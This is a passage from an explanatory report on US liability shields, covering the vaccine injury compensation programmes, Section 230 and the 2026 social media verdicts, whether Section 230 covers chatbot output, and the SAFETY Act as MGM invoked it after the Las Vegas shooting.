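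Product liability law recognises three kinds of defect: a mistake in manufacture, an inadequate warning and a bad design. Under the Act, manufacturers are not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if the company could have used a safer design. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to two. It reasoned that a different design could always have avoided a side effect, so the parents' reading would make the word "unavoidable" redundant. The Act mentions manufacture and warnings but not design, and the Court took the omission to be deliberate. It also doubted that manufacturers would have returned to the market if they had to pay for the fund and still face suits over design.

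The dissenting justices would have allowed a suit where a feasible design could have removed the side effect without compromising the vaccine's cost or usefulness. The majority replied that judges would have no way to decide how much extra cost or lost effectiveness was too much. The criticism is fair, though courts face the same difficulty with designs for cars and ladders.

After *Bruesewitz*, a family can still sue over a contaminated or badly made batch. Suits over warnings are much harder to win, because a manufacturer that followed federal rules and warned the patient's doctor is generally protected unless the family has clear and convincing evidence of negligence, fraud or another unlawful act. Federal approval gives the makers of some medical devices similar protection from state lawsuits, but there is no fund for the people those devices injure.

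The dissent also worried that nobody would make manufacturers improve their designs, while the majority trusted federal agencies to do so. The history of the whooping cough vaccine partly supports both views. American doctors switched to a purified version with fewer side effects while the shield was in force, but they did not begin using it for infants until 1996, fifteen years after Japan introduced such a vaccine.

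Some lawyers now file claims with the programme only so that their clients can go on to sue. Since 2022 hundreds of people have sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against the human papillomavirus. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes one lawyer who had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions so that clients could sue. The chief special master refused to pay that lawyer's fees in one case where the petition itself showed that the client never meant to pursue the claim. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that people who miss the programme's filing deadline cannot sue the manufacturer either.

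### What the programme has paid

HRSA, the federal health agency that helps run the programme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that people had filed about 30,100 petitions by August 1, 2026. Of the 26,670 petitions with a decision, almost exactly half succeeded. Claimants had received $5.0 billion and lawyers another $650 million.

The overall split is even, but the success rate has risen sharply. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) puts it at 28% for petitions decided from 2006 to 2015 and 77% for those decided in the following ten years. The programme dismissed thousands of autism claims in the first period, and in 2017 the health department added shoulder injuries from vaccination to the Table. Most petitions now concern flu vaccine, which many adults receive every year.

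| | Fiscal year 2000 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Awards paid | 136 | 1,037 |
| Average award to claimants | $926,000 | $138,000 |
| Lawyers' share of total payments | 4% | 31% |

Congress designed the programme for badly injured children, but much of its work now involves adults with shoulder injuries. Awards have become smaller mainly because the injuries are milder, but a claim for a shoulder injury still needs a lawyer and medical records.

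Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines from 2006 to 2024, and 11,050 petitions filed in those years have succeeded, or about two per million doses. This rate is not a reliable measure of how often vaccines cause harm, because the government settled about 60% of the successful cases without concluding that the vaccine caused the injury, and some injured people never file.

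The programme has been much slower than Congress intended. The Act gives special masters 240 days to decide, but HRSA says a decision usually takes two to three years. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years, or three and a half without the autism claims. Congress still allows only eight special masters. At the end of September 2025 more than 3,400 petitions were waiting, about 425 per special master.

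A shortage of money has not caused the delay. The vaccine fund already held $4.66 billion in September 2025, whereas the nuclear industry's pool would collect most of its money after an accident. But the vaccine tax brought in only $131 million that year, while the programme spent $314 million. Interest of $169 million covered most of the difference.

### The autism claims

In 1998 a British medical journal published a study, which it later retracted, suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Campaigners also blamed thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that manufacturers had used in several other childhood vaccines. American families filed 5,499 petitions from fiscal year 2002 to 2005, most of them over autism. That was six times as many petitions as in the previous four years.

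Autism was not on the Table, so each family had to prove that vaccines had caused it. Eight special masters could not have heard thousands of cases one by one, and the cases all raised the same scientific question. In July 2002 the chief special master created the Omnibus Autism Proceeding, in which a committee of the families' lawyers would present their general theories through a few test cases. The other families could wait for the results, or leave the programme and sue once 240 days had passed.

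The first theory was that thimerosal weakened children's immune systems, which let the measles virus in the MMR vaccine survive, inflame the gut and damage the brain. The test cases of Michelle Cedillo, Yates Hazlehurst and Colten Snyder each went before a different special master. The families relied heavily on a Dublin laboratory that had reported finding measles virus in tissue from children with autism. Government experts testified that contamination probably explained its results. On February 12, 2009, all three special masters rejected the theory and found the laboratory's work unreliable. A federal appeals court upheld the Hazlehurst and Cedillo decisions in 2010.

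The second theory blamed thimerosal alone. On March 12, 2010, the same three special masters rejected it in test cases brought by the King, Mead and Dwyer families. The lawyers had planned a third set of cases, on the MMR vaccine alone, but dropped it because they had already presented the evidence. The programme then dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in two years. From 2011 to 2014 it made 2,635 payments, totalling $28 million, to lawyers in dismissed cases.

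In 2007 the government conceded that vaccines had worsened Hannah Poling's rare disorder of the cells' energy supply, and that this had led to brain damage with features of autism. Many campaigners took this as an admission that vaccines cause autism in other children, which the government had not conceded.

The programme survived mainly because the evidence was against the claims, and a shield faces much less pressure when the alleged harm turns out not to be real. The programme's design also helped. The special masters spent weeks hearing experts and explained their decisions at length, whereas dozens of juries might have disagreed with one another. Because the families were claiming against the government, some 5,000 petitions did not drive manufacturers out of the market the way a few hundred lawsuits had in the 1980s.

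Congress came closer to damaging the programme than the families did. In November 2002 it quietly added a provision to the law creating the Department of Homeland Security that extended the shield to makers of thimerosal. Public reaction was so hostile that Congress repealed the provision within three months.

The families had little reason to be satisfied with the process, since many waited eight years or more to learn that they had lost. The rulings did not end the political campaign.

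### The emergency programme and COVID-19

People injured by COVID-19 vaccines cannot use this programme. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary protect the makers and suppliers of emergency vaccines and drugs from all lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. In place of the right to sue, Congress created the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which gives claimants much less than the older programme does.

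| | VICP (routine vaccines) | CICP (emergency vaccines and drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to the courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Deadline to file | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid, even if the claim fails | Never paid |
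| Source of money | A tax on each dose | Sums that Congress votes each year |
| Share of decided claims that succeed | 50% | 2% |

By June 1, 2026, people had filed 14,760 claims with the CICP, about three quarters of them over COVID-19 vaccines. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) records 8,004 decisions, of which 149 found the claimant eligible. Only 90 people had received money. The first 81 payments totalled just over $13 million, by KFF's count, and three people received about $10 million of that. Sixty of the 81 received less than $10,000.

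Some of the rejected claims were weak. Many applicants did not send the required medical records, and fear of a new vaccine probably led some people to blame it for unrelated illnesses. But good claims also fail because of the rules. Someone who learns only 14 months after vaccination that the vaccine caused an illness has already missed the deadline. Unlike the older programme, the CICP has no table of presumed injuries for COVID-19 vaccines, so staff examine every case individually. Applicants must also pay for any legal help themselves.

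Congress designed the CICP for emergencies of limited size, but Americans had received more than 670 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine by May 2023. Manufacturers' liability protection lasts until the end of 2029, long after the emergency. The protection achieved its purpose for supply, since manufacturers produced the vaccines very quickly, but injured people bore most of their losses themselves.

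Moving COVID-19 vaccines into the older programme would give claimants better terms. It would also give eight special masters up to 11,000 additional claims, more than eight years' worth of petitions at the 2025 rate.

### A challenge from within the government

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had founded an anti-vaccine group, became health secretary in February 2025. That year he called the VICP a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" and promised to overhaul it. He offered no evidence of corruption, as KFF notes, though the programme does have delays. He wants it to compensate more conditions, including autism, and some of his allies have proposed as many as 300 additions to the Table.

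Kennedy began with the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on which vaccines to recommend. He removed all 17 members on June 9, 2025, and later appointed replacements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026). A separate commission, which reviews changes to the Vaccine Injury Table, met on December 29, 2025, for the first time in more than a year, as Bloomberg Government's *Childhood Vaccine Injuries Group to Meet Under Kennedy Pressure* (2025) had announced. The biotechnology industry's trade group urged the commission to keep its existing principles for changing the Table.

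In January 2026 the CDC ended its recommendation that all children receive six vaccines, including the flu vaccine. It did not consult its advisory committee, even though Kennedy had chosen the members. The American Academy of Pediatrics challenged the new schedule, and on March 16 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended it. *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the judge found the CDC probably had no authority to act without the committee and had not properly explained why it abandoned a decades-old practice. The government appealed on April 29.

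A month later the president signed an executive order telling the CDC and its committee to review the schedule again. But the judge's order also kept the committee from meeting, and the committee still could not meet in October, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). That month Kennedy opened a federal clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, and the department proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries. More reports could be used to argue for adding conditions to the Table, although they would not show that vaccines had caused the injuries.

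Kennedy also claimed that doctors who depart from the CDC's recommendations lose their protection from lawsuits. This looks wrong under current law, because the shield applies to any vaccine on the Table, whether or not the CDC recommends it for a particular child.

In July 2025 Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to let injured people sue vaccine makers without going through either programme, and Representative Thomas Massie introduced one to repeal the PREP Act. An earlier bill, last introduced in 2022–2023, would have kept the VICP but added special masters, raised the $250,000 limits with inflation and moved COVID-19 vaccines into it. Both programmes were still operating under their existing laws in autumn 2026.

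### What an official can change without Congress

Much of the shield rests on a statute, but the Table is a regulation, and the health secretary can rewrite parts of it.

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Add or remove an injury, or change how soon it must begin | A regulation |
| Add a new vaccine | A CDC recommendation, a regulation and a tax from Congress |
| Remove a vaccine | Unclear; the Act does not expressly allow it |
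| Raise the $250,000 limits or appoint more than eight special masters | An act of Congress |
| Let people sue over vaccine design, or without filing a petition first | An act of Congress |
| Create a table of injuries for COVID-19 vaccines | A regulation |

To change the injuries on the Table, the secretary must give the advisory commission at least 90 days to comment and the public 180 days. Anyone harmed by the change can then challenge it in court. These steps delay changes, but a determined secretary can still make them. The health department proposed adding shoulder injuries in 2015 and added them in 2017. In January 2021 it issued a rule removing them, which the next administration withdrew.

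Adding injuries to the Table could exhaust the fund, even though it looks generous to claimants. If 5,000 children with autism each received the average award from 2000, the bill would be $4.6 billion, nearly everything the fund held in September 2025. Far more than 5,000 could apply, because the Act gives people two years after a change to the Table to claim for injuries that occurred up to eight years before it. If the money ran out, manufacturers would still have their immunity. Unless Congress raised the tax, families would then have neither a useful right to sue nor a fund able to pay them, much like people injured by COVID-19 vaccines.

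Removing a vaccine would have the opposite effect. If the suspended schedule took effect, the secretary could argue that the flu vaccine no longer belongs on the Table because the CDC no longer recommends it for every child. If the secretary removed it, people injured by it could sue the manufacturers directly, and the manufacturers would still owe the tax until Congress ended it. Flu vaccine accounts for three quarters of the successful petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, so removing it would eliminate most of the programme's current work. No court has decided whether the secretary has the power to do this.

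The secretary could also face a lawsuit for doing too little. In 2026 a group of lawyers for claimants demanded that Kennedy add to the Table injuries that some studies have associated with vaccines, and threatened to sue if he refused. In October the Table still listed 14 injuries.

Kennedy has more discretion over the emergency programme, because the PREP Act does not require a commission's advice or a public comment period. The health department plans a table of injuries presumed to be caused by COVID-19 vaccines, which first appeared on the government's agenda in 2023, under President Biden. It scheduled the proposal for November 2026, with comments until January 2027, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. Richard Hughes, a lawyer quoted there, saw a benefit for injured people but feared that Kennedy could make a scientifically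 unsound decision and then argue that no court could review it.

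## Immunity without a fund or a standard: Section 230

Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects a website from most lawsuits over what its users post, however careless the site has been. Vaccine makers pay a tax on each dose in return for their protection, and reactor owners have to join an insurance pool, but websites give nothing in return for theirs. Congress created no fund for people injured by users' posts, set no safety standard for the sites and gave the law no expiry date.

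### The problem Congress wanted to solve

In October 1994 an anonymous user of a message board on Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The brokerage sued Prodigy for libel. Libel law holds a publisher, such as a newspaper, responsible for everything it prints, but it holds a distributor, such as a bookshop, responsible only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was libellous.

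In 1991 a federal court had treated CompuServe, a rival service that did not review its forums, as a distributor. In 1995 a New York judge decided that Prodigy was a publisher, because it screened posts for offensive words and appointed volunteers to enforce its rules. The two rulings together meant that a service took on more legal risk by trying to keep its boards clean than by ignoring them. (Stratton Oakmont's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

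Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to reverse the Prodigy decision. Under its main clause, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second clause protects a site that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A third pre-empts state laws that conflict with the section.

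Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and a site remains liable for content it helped create.

### How Zeran v. AOL made the immunity broad

Section 230's main clause does not contain the word "immunity", and in 1996 courts could have read it narrowly. Under that reading, a website would no longer count as a publisher but would still count as a distributor, so it would have to act once someone warned it about a harmful post.

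Kenneth Zeran made this argument. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted an AOL advertisement for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with it. Callers threatened to kill him, and at the worst point his phone rang about every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing. He sued the company for removing them too slowly and refusing to post a retraction.

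In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled for AOL, holding that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects a website even after it has been warned about a post. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, a service receiving thousands of them would find it easiest to delete every post complained about, whether or not it was true. Nobody identified the person who posted the advertisements, so Zeran recovered nothing.

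The court's reasoning is persuasive for a harsh restaurant review, where the service cannot easily tell who is right. It is weaker for Zeran's case, because AOL could have checked his story with one phone call. But other courts followed the decision, and the immunity came to cover careless sites as well as careful ones. A site's expected liability for its users' posts is close to zero, so taking precautions against them saves it almost nothing in liability. Sites still have other reasons to take care, because advertisers and users dislike abuse.

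*From the Courtroom to Congress*, Leary's (2026) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, lists cases in which companies later invoked Section 230. They include suits over illegal gun sales, terrorist material that algorithms spread, and an app that an adult used to groom and abuse a child. In the app case, seven of the fifteen judges on a federal appeals court wanted to reconsider the immunity, one short of a majority.

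Leary, a law professor who wants Congress to act, also argues that the immunity kept the companies' internal decisions secret. A suit that ends at the first hearing never reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents. The public learned from a leak to the Wall Street Journal in 2021, and only later from trials, what Meta knew about harm to teenagers.

### The 2018 exception for sex trafficking

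The first successful campaign to narrow the law arose over Backpage, a classified advertising site. Three women sued Backpage and said that traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors. They alleged that Backpage had designed its site to help traffickers, for example by accepting anonymous payments and removing location data from photographs. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit because it considered these to be decisions about publishing other people's advertisements. The court said that anyone who disliked the result should ask Congress to change the law.

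A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited advertisements before publishing them, deleting words that suggested a person was a child. That evidence might have defeated the immunity, since a site is liable for content it helps create, but the women's case had ended before they could obtain it.

In April 2018 Congress enacted the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, by votes of 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. It also removed Section 230 as a defence to certain state prosecutions and to victims' suits under the federal trafficking law.

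Federal agents seized and closed Backpage five days before the president signed the new law, using older criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked.

The Government Accountability Office reviewed the law in 2021 and found that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once in almost three years. No victim had obtained restitution or damages under the provision that created it. Prosecutors preferred racketeering and money-laundering charges, which they already knew how to prove. The review also found that the trade had moved to sites abroad, which made evidence harder to collect, though some of that change resulted from the seizure of Backpage rather than the statute.

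Victims' suits have also faced a high bar. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected claims against Reddit over sexual images of children. It held that the exception applies only if the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking, and that turning a blind eye is not enough.

FOSTA gave victims very little in its first years, but it had clearer effects on lawful activity. Within days of the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its whole personals section, including lawful ads, because it did not want to risk its other services. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group that campaigns for sex workers, most respondents reported less stable finances and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group opposed the law and the sample was small, so the figures are weak evidence of how common these harms were.

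### Claims about the product instead of the post

Courts have narrowed the immunity more than Congress has. Section 230 protects a site from liability as the publisher of someone else's information, so lawyers looked for claims about the company's own conduct.

In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles per hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed. Their parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for recording more than 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew this. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) a federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed because Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product by removing the filter, without reading or deleting users' messages.

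This test explains why an earlier design claim failed. A man's former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send strangers to the man's home for sex. The man argued that the app lacked basic safety features, but in 2019 another appeals court held that the harm came from what a user had posted.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court used a different argument. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's algorithm showed her videos of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. The court held that recommending those videos to her was TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 covers only other people's speech. It relied on a Supreme Court decision from the previous month, which had described a platform's selection of posts as expression.

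This theory applies much more widely than *Lemmon*, because almost every large platform recommends content. But if a recommendation is the company's own speech, the company can claim First Amendment protection for it. Other courts have rejected the theory. In 2025 a New York appeals court held that Section 230 barred suits over the racist material that social media platforms had shown to the man who murdered ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in 2023 but decided the case before it on other grounds.

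In the social media addiction suits, thousands of young people, school districts and states use the *Lemmon* approach, alleging that platforms harmed children through features such as endless feeds, autoplay and weak age checks. The trial judge in the federal cases assessed each feature separately. She allowed claims about poor parental controls and age checks, but barred claims that a platform should have ended its feed at some point or limited session length by default.

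Those lines are hard to defend in every case. Autoplay passes the *Lemmon* test because a company can switch it off without removing any video. But Snap created the speed filter itself, whereas autoplay can do harm only by playing videos, most of which users make. After losing in Los Angeles, Meta argued that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. An appeals court could accept that argument.

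### The verdicts of 2026

The Los Angeles case was the first addiction suit to reach a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley, blamed social media for an addiction that began in her childhood and worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

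In early June, the judge refused to order a new trial. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), and the appeals are pending.

In the same month as the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state's attorney general. The state relied on consumer protection law, so it did not have to prove that Instagram had injured any particular child. The jury found that Meta had made misleading statements about safety and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. In August the judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community as a whole. That money will go to state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta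 to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*).

AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts the total at $942 million and Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta makes that much profit in about six days.

Later that August Meta agreed to a much larger payment, after four states had begun a trial against it in federal court in Oakland and the head of Instagram had started to testify. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the deal covers claims by 47 states. Meta also agreed to daily time limits for children, an end to push notifications during school hours, and stronger age checks. Some of these measures resemble ones that the federal judge had said Section 230 barred plaintiffs from demanding, so the states gained more by settling than they might have won on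 the design claims alone.

A second New Mexico case, about privacy, arose from Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles and used it to target advertisements in 2016. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully misled users on 26 occasions about privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations of state law, each with a penalty of up to $5,000.

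The maximum penalty was therefore about $219 billion. On October 21 the judge reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The debt grows by 15% a year, or more than $10 million a day, until Meta pays (Hendricks, 2026, *No corporation is too powerful*). Meta's chief legal officer called the suit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and said the company would win on appeal (ABC News, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*). No appeals court has yet reviewed either New Mexico judgment.

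| Case | Legal theory | Sum | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Negligent design | $6 million | The injured user |
| New Mexico, child safety | Misleading and unfair practices, public nuisance | $942 million | The state |
| Settlement with 47 states | Consumer protection, children's privacy | $17 billion | The states |
| New Mexico, privacy | Misleading statements | $25 billion | The state |

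Only the Los Angeles verdict clearly tests whether design claims can avoid Section 230. The immunity covers only information from "another" person, so it never protected a company's own statements about safety or privacy. Much of the New Mexico judgments would therefore probably stand even if courts rejected every design claim.

The table also bears on fairness to victims, because only $6 million of the roughly $43 billion in judgments and settlements, or about one dollar in 7,000, is due to an injured person. Spending on schools and state programmes may help children in general, but it does not compensate the ones who were hurt. Thousands of individual suits are still pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won what Kaley did, they would receive $18 billion, so the companies have far more at stake in the appeal in her case than the $6 million she was awarded.

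Ordinary claims over users' content still fail. On the day of the Los Angeles verdict, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that a federal judge in California had dismissed a suit over ads by fraudsters posing as financial advisers. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads.

### Protection from paying or protection from trial

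In August 2026 a federal appeals court weakened the immunity in another way. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss must normally go through trial before appealing. Courts make an exception for immunities that include a right not to face trial, such as the one that protects government officials. Meta claimed that right when the trial judge let the states' and school districts' claims proceed.

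The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) held that Section 230 "provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". That holding meant Meta could not get an early decision on whether design claims fall outside Section 230, and the court did not decide the question itself. The Oakland trial began about a week later, and Meta settled before the end of the month.

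Cope (2026) criticises the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. Section 230 provides that "no cause of action may be brought" and "no liability may be imposed" under conflicting state law, and Cope argues that the first phrase means nothing if the law protects only against liability. Cope also points out that in 2008 a larger panel of the same court said the law protects websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles".

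The textual argument is good, but the title of Cope's post overstates the consequences. A trial judge can still dismiss a weak suit at the start, and most judges will. The ruling affects a website only when the judge refuses to dismiss. A small site may well then have to settle a case it would have won on appeal.

In August, Meta also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that had allowed the state's addiction claims to proceed, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). Meta relies on the First Amendment as well as Section 230, so it would still have an argument if the courts abandoned the immunity.

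### The bills to end the law

In December 2025, members of both chambers introduced bills to end Section 230. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), S. 3546, would repeal the law two years after the bill's enactment. Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Dick Durbin lead its ten sponsors, who are split evenly between the parties.

Some of them use repeal mainly as a threat. In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office, Senator Richard Blumenthal said companies must "either negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever". Durbin again called for ending the law after the March verdicts.

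Harriet Hageman's House bill, H.R. 6746, would add a sunset to Section 230 so that Congress has to debate it periodically, much as it did with the Price-Anderson Act. The nuclear law's deadlines produced reforms, but Congress could safely miss them because existing reactors kept their protection. If Section 230 lapsed, every website would lose its protection for new claims at once, so a deadline would put much more pressure on both sides.

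Senator Marsha Blackburn has also included an end to Section 230 in a draft of a wider bill on AI.

The sponsors agree that the law should change but disagree about what is wrong with it. Durbin objects that platforms leave up too much harmful material. In *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office objects that they take down too much, and Hageman wants to limit protection for removals to "unlawful" content. Blackburn, who sponsors the Senate bill alongside Durbin, also accuses the companies of censoring conservatives. A platform could not satisfy both groups, and it is hard to see what replacement they could agree on.

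Industry pressure matters too. Leary cites a study that found eight large technology companies spent $71 million lobbying Congress in a year, and that Meta had about one lobbyist for every six members. The Senate sent S. 3546 to its Commerce Committee. Congress has enacted none of these proposals, and any bill it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### The case for keeping it

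The law protects local message boards, people who host comments on a blog and people who forward an email, as well as the large platforms that get most of the attention. Masnick and Beadon argue in *Section 230*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, that the law's real value is in ending baseless cases as early as possible.

Suppose a business threatens to sue a hobby forum over a negative but truthful review. The forum would probably win eventually, because truth is a defence to libel and the First Amendment protects opinions. But proving that a review is true requires evidence, and a case that reaches discovery can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Section 230 spares the forum this by requiring it to show only that someone else wrote the review. Without that protection, it would be sensible for the forum to delete the review, because it would lose almost nothing, and the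 harm would fall on the reviewer and future customers.

Craigslist's response to the 2018 law is evidence that sites behave this way. Repeal could also bring back the Prodigy problem, because courts would again have to decide whether a site that moderates its users is a publisher.

Critics reply that the law has outlived its purpose. Senator Amy Klobuchar notes that Congress meant to give small companies room to innovate, and that some of them are now worth trillions of dollars. Critics made the same objection to the airline limits once airlines had matured. Congress could restrict the immunity to small sites, but large platforms host most of what people write online, so they would have the most lawful speech to delete if they lost it.

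The argument that liability would lead companies to delete lawful speech is much weaker for claims about a product's design. A company can switch off autoplay for children, or check users' ages more carefully, without deleting anyone's posts. The best case for Section 230 therefore supports strong immunity for users' posts and weaker immunity, or none, for the features a company builds around them.

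### Whether it covers what a chatbot writes

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that another person provided. The company is not protected if it was responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a user asks a question and the company's chatbot composes a new answer, the company looks at least partly responsible for that answer. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, have both said it does not cover such text, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

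The best-known early rulings did not settle whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, which had relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230. The same month a Georgia judge applied ordinary libel law in rejecting a radio host's claim against OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT.

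A company would have a better argument for immunity if its chatbot had only repeated someone else's words, for example by quoting a web page in answer to a search. It would still have to explain why selecting, shortening and rewriting the page does not count as helping to develop the result.

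## Protection earned by meeting a safety standard

Unlike Section 230, some shields cover only companies or products that meet a safety standard. These laws vary in who writes the standard, who checks compliance and what a company gains by complying. A seller of certified anti-terrorism products gets something close to immunity, while a carmaker can follow every federal safety rule and still lose a lawsuit.

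### The SAFETY Act of 2002

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress worried that companies would not sell security products if one failure could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of November 2002 therefore limits what victims of a terrorist attack can recover from sellers whose products or services the Department of Homeland Security has approved.

Approval comes at two levels. "Designation" caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. Under the U.S. Code's *Litigation management*, the department cannot require more insurance than private insurers will reasonably sell, or so much that the premiums distort the product's price. Victims cannot win punitive damages, and courts reduce their compensation by any payments from other sources, such as their own insurance. "Certification" adds a rebuttable presumption that the seller is not liable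 at all for claims such as defective design. Victims can defeat the presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it gave information to the department.

Suppose the department requires a security company to carry $50 million of insurance, and an attack causes $800 million of harm. If the company has only a designation, victims can recover from it at most about six cents per dollar of harm. If it also has a certification, they may recover nothing from it.

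The Department of Homeland Security checks products largely against the seller's own description of them, not against a common safety standard. Its *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) list seven criteria, including the product's effectiveness, the seller's potential liability and the chance that the seller would keep the product off the market without protection, but a product need not meet them all. For certification, the department must also find that the product is safe, performs as intended and conforms to the seller's specifications, and the seller supplies the safety analyses.

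Designations usually last five years and can be renewed. A seller that lets its insurance lapse during that period keeps its liability cap, so victims could be left with a capped claim against a company that has no insurance to pay it.

Few companies applied at first. The department approved six technologies in the first sixteen months, then simplified the process and approved another 68 in the next fourteen months. By 2018 it had approved more than a thousand, including security arrangements at Yankee Stadium and Madison Square Garden.

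### The Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, a gunman on the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into a music festival across the street, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival site. The first victim to sue did so ten days later. A lawyer for several others said the hotel had ignored warning signs while the gunman, a frequent gambler there, took bags of weapons up to his room.

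MGM had no approval under the SAFETY Act, but the department had certified the crowd-management services of Contemporary Services Corporation, which provided security at the festival. The certification came less than six months before the shooting, according to Claims Journal (2018).

In July 2018 MGM used that certification to sue victims who had already sued it or threatened to. The Nevada Independent's *Liability and an obscure law* reports that MGM filed suits in eight states and asked for a ruling that it was not liable, without seeking money. There were eventually more than 1,900 defendants.

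MGM relied on the department's 2006 regulations, which interpret the Act to mean that victims can sue only the seller of an approved product, not its buyers or "downstream users". MGM argued that it was such a user because it had helped arrange the festival's security. If a court had agreed, the victims could have sued only the security company, which was presumptively protected by its certification, so they might have had no company to pay them.

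The argument had a large gap because the department's reading covers claims about how the approved product performed, and the victims were complaining about the hotel, where Contemporary Services was not in charge of security. Robert Rabin, a Stanford expert on tort law, compared the case to a stadium that uses a certified security company. If a drinks seller there serves 20 beers to someone who then drives and injures a pedestrian, nobody would expect the Act to protect the seller.

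MGM also had to show that the shooting was an "act of terrorism", although investigators never established a motive. The Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors, claiming a Sept. 11-era terrorism law* (2018) describes MGM's argument that the Act covers mass shootings without a known motive. This reading is fair because the definition requires an unlawful act with a weapon intended to cause mass injury or loss and does not mention motive. But the homeland security secretary must also determine that the act was terrorism. MGM said a judge could decide instead. The department replied that only the secretary had that power and had not used it.

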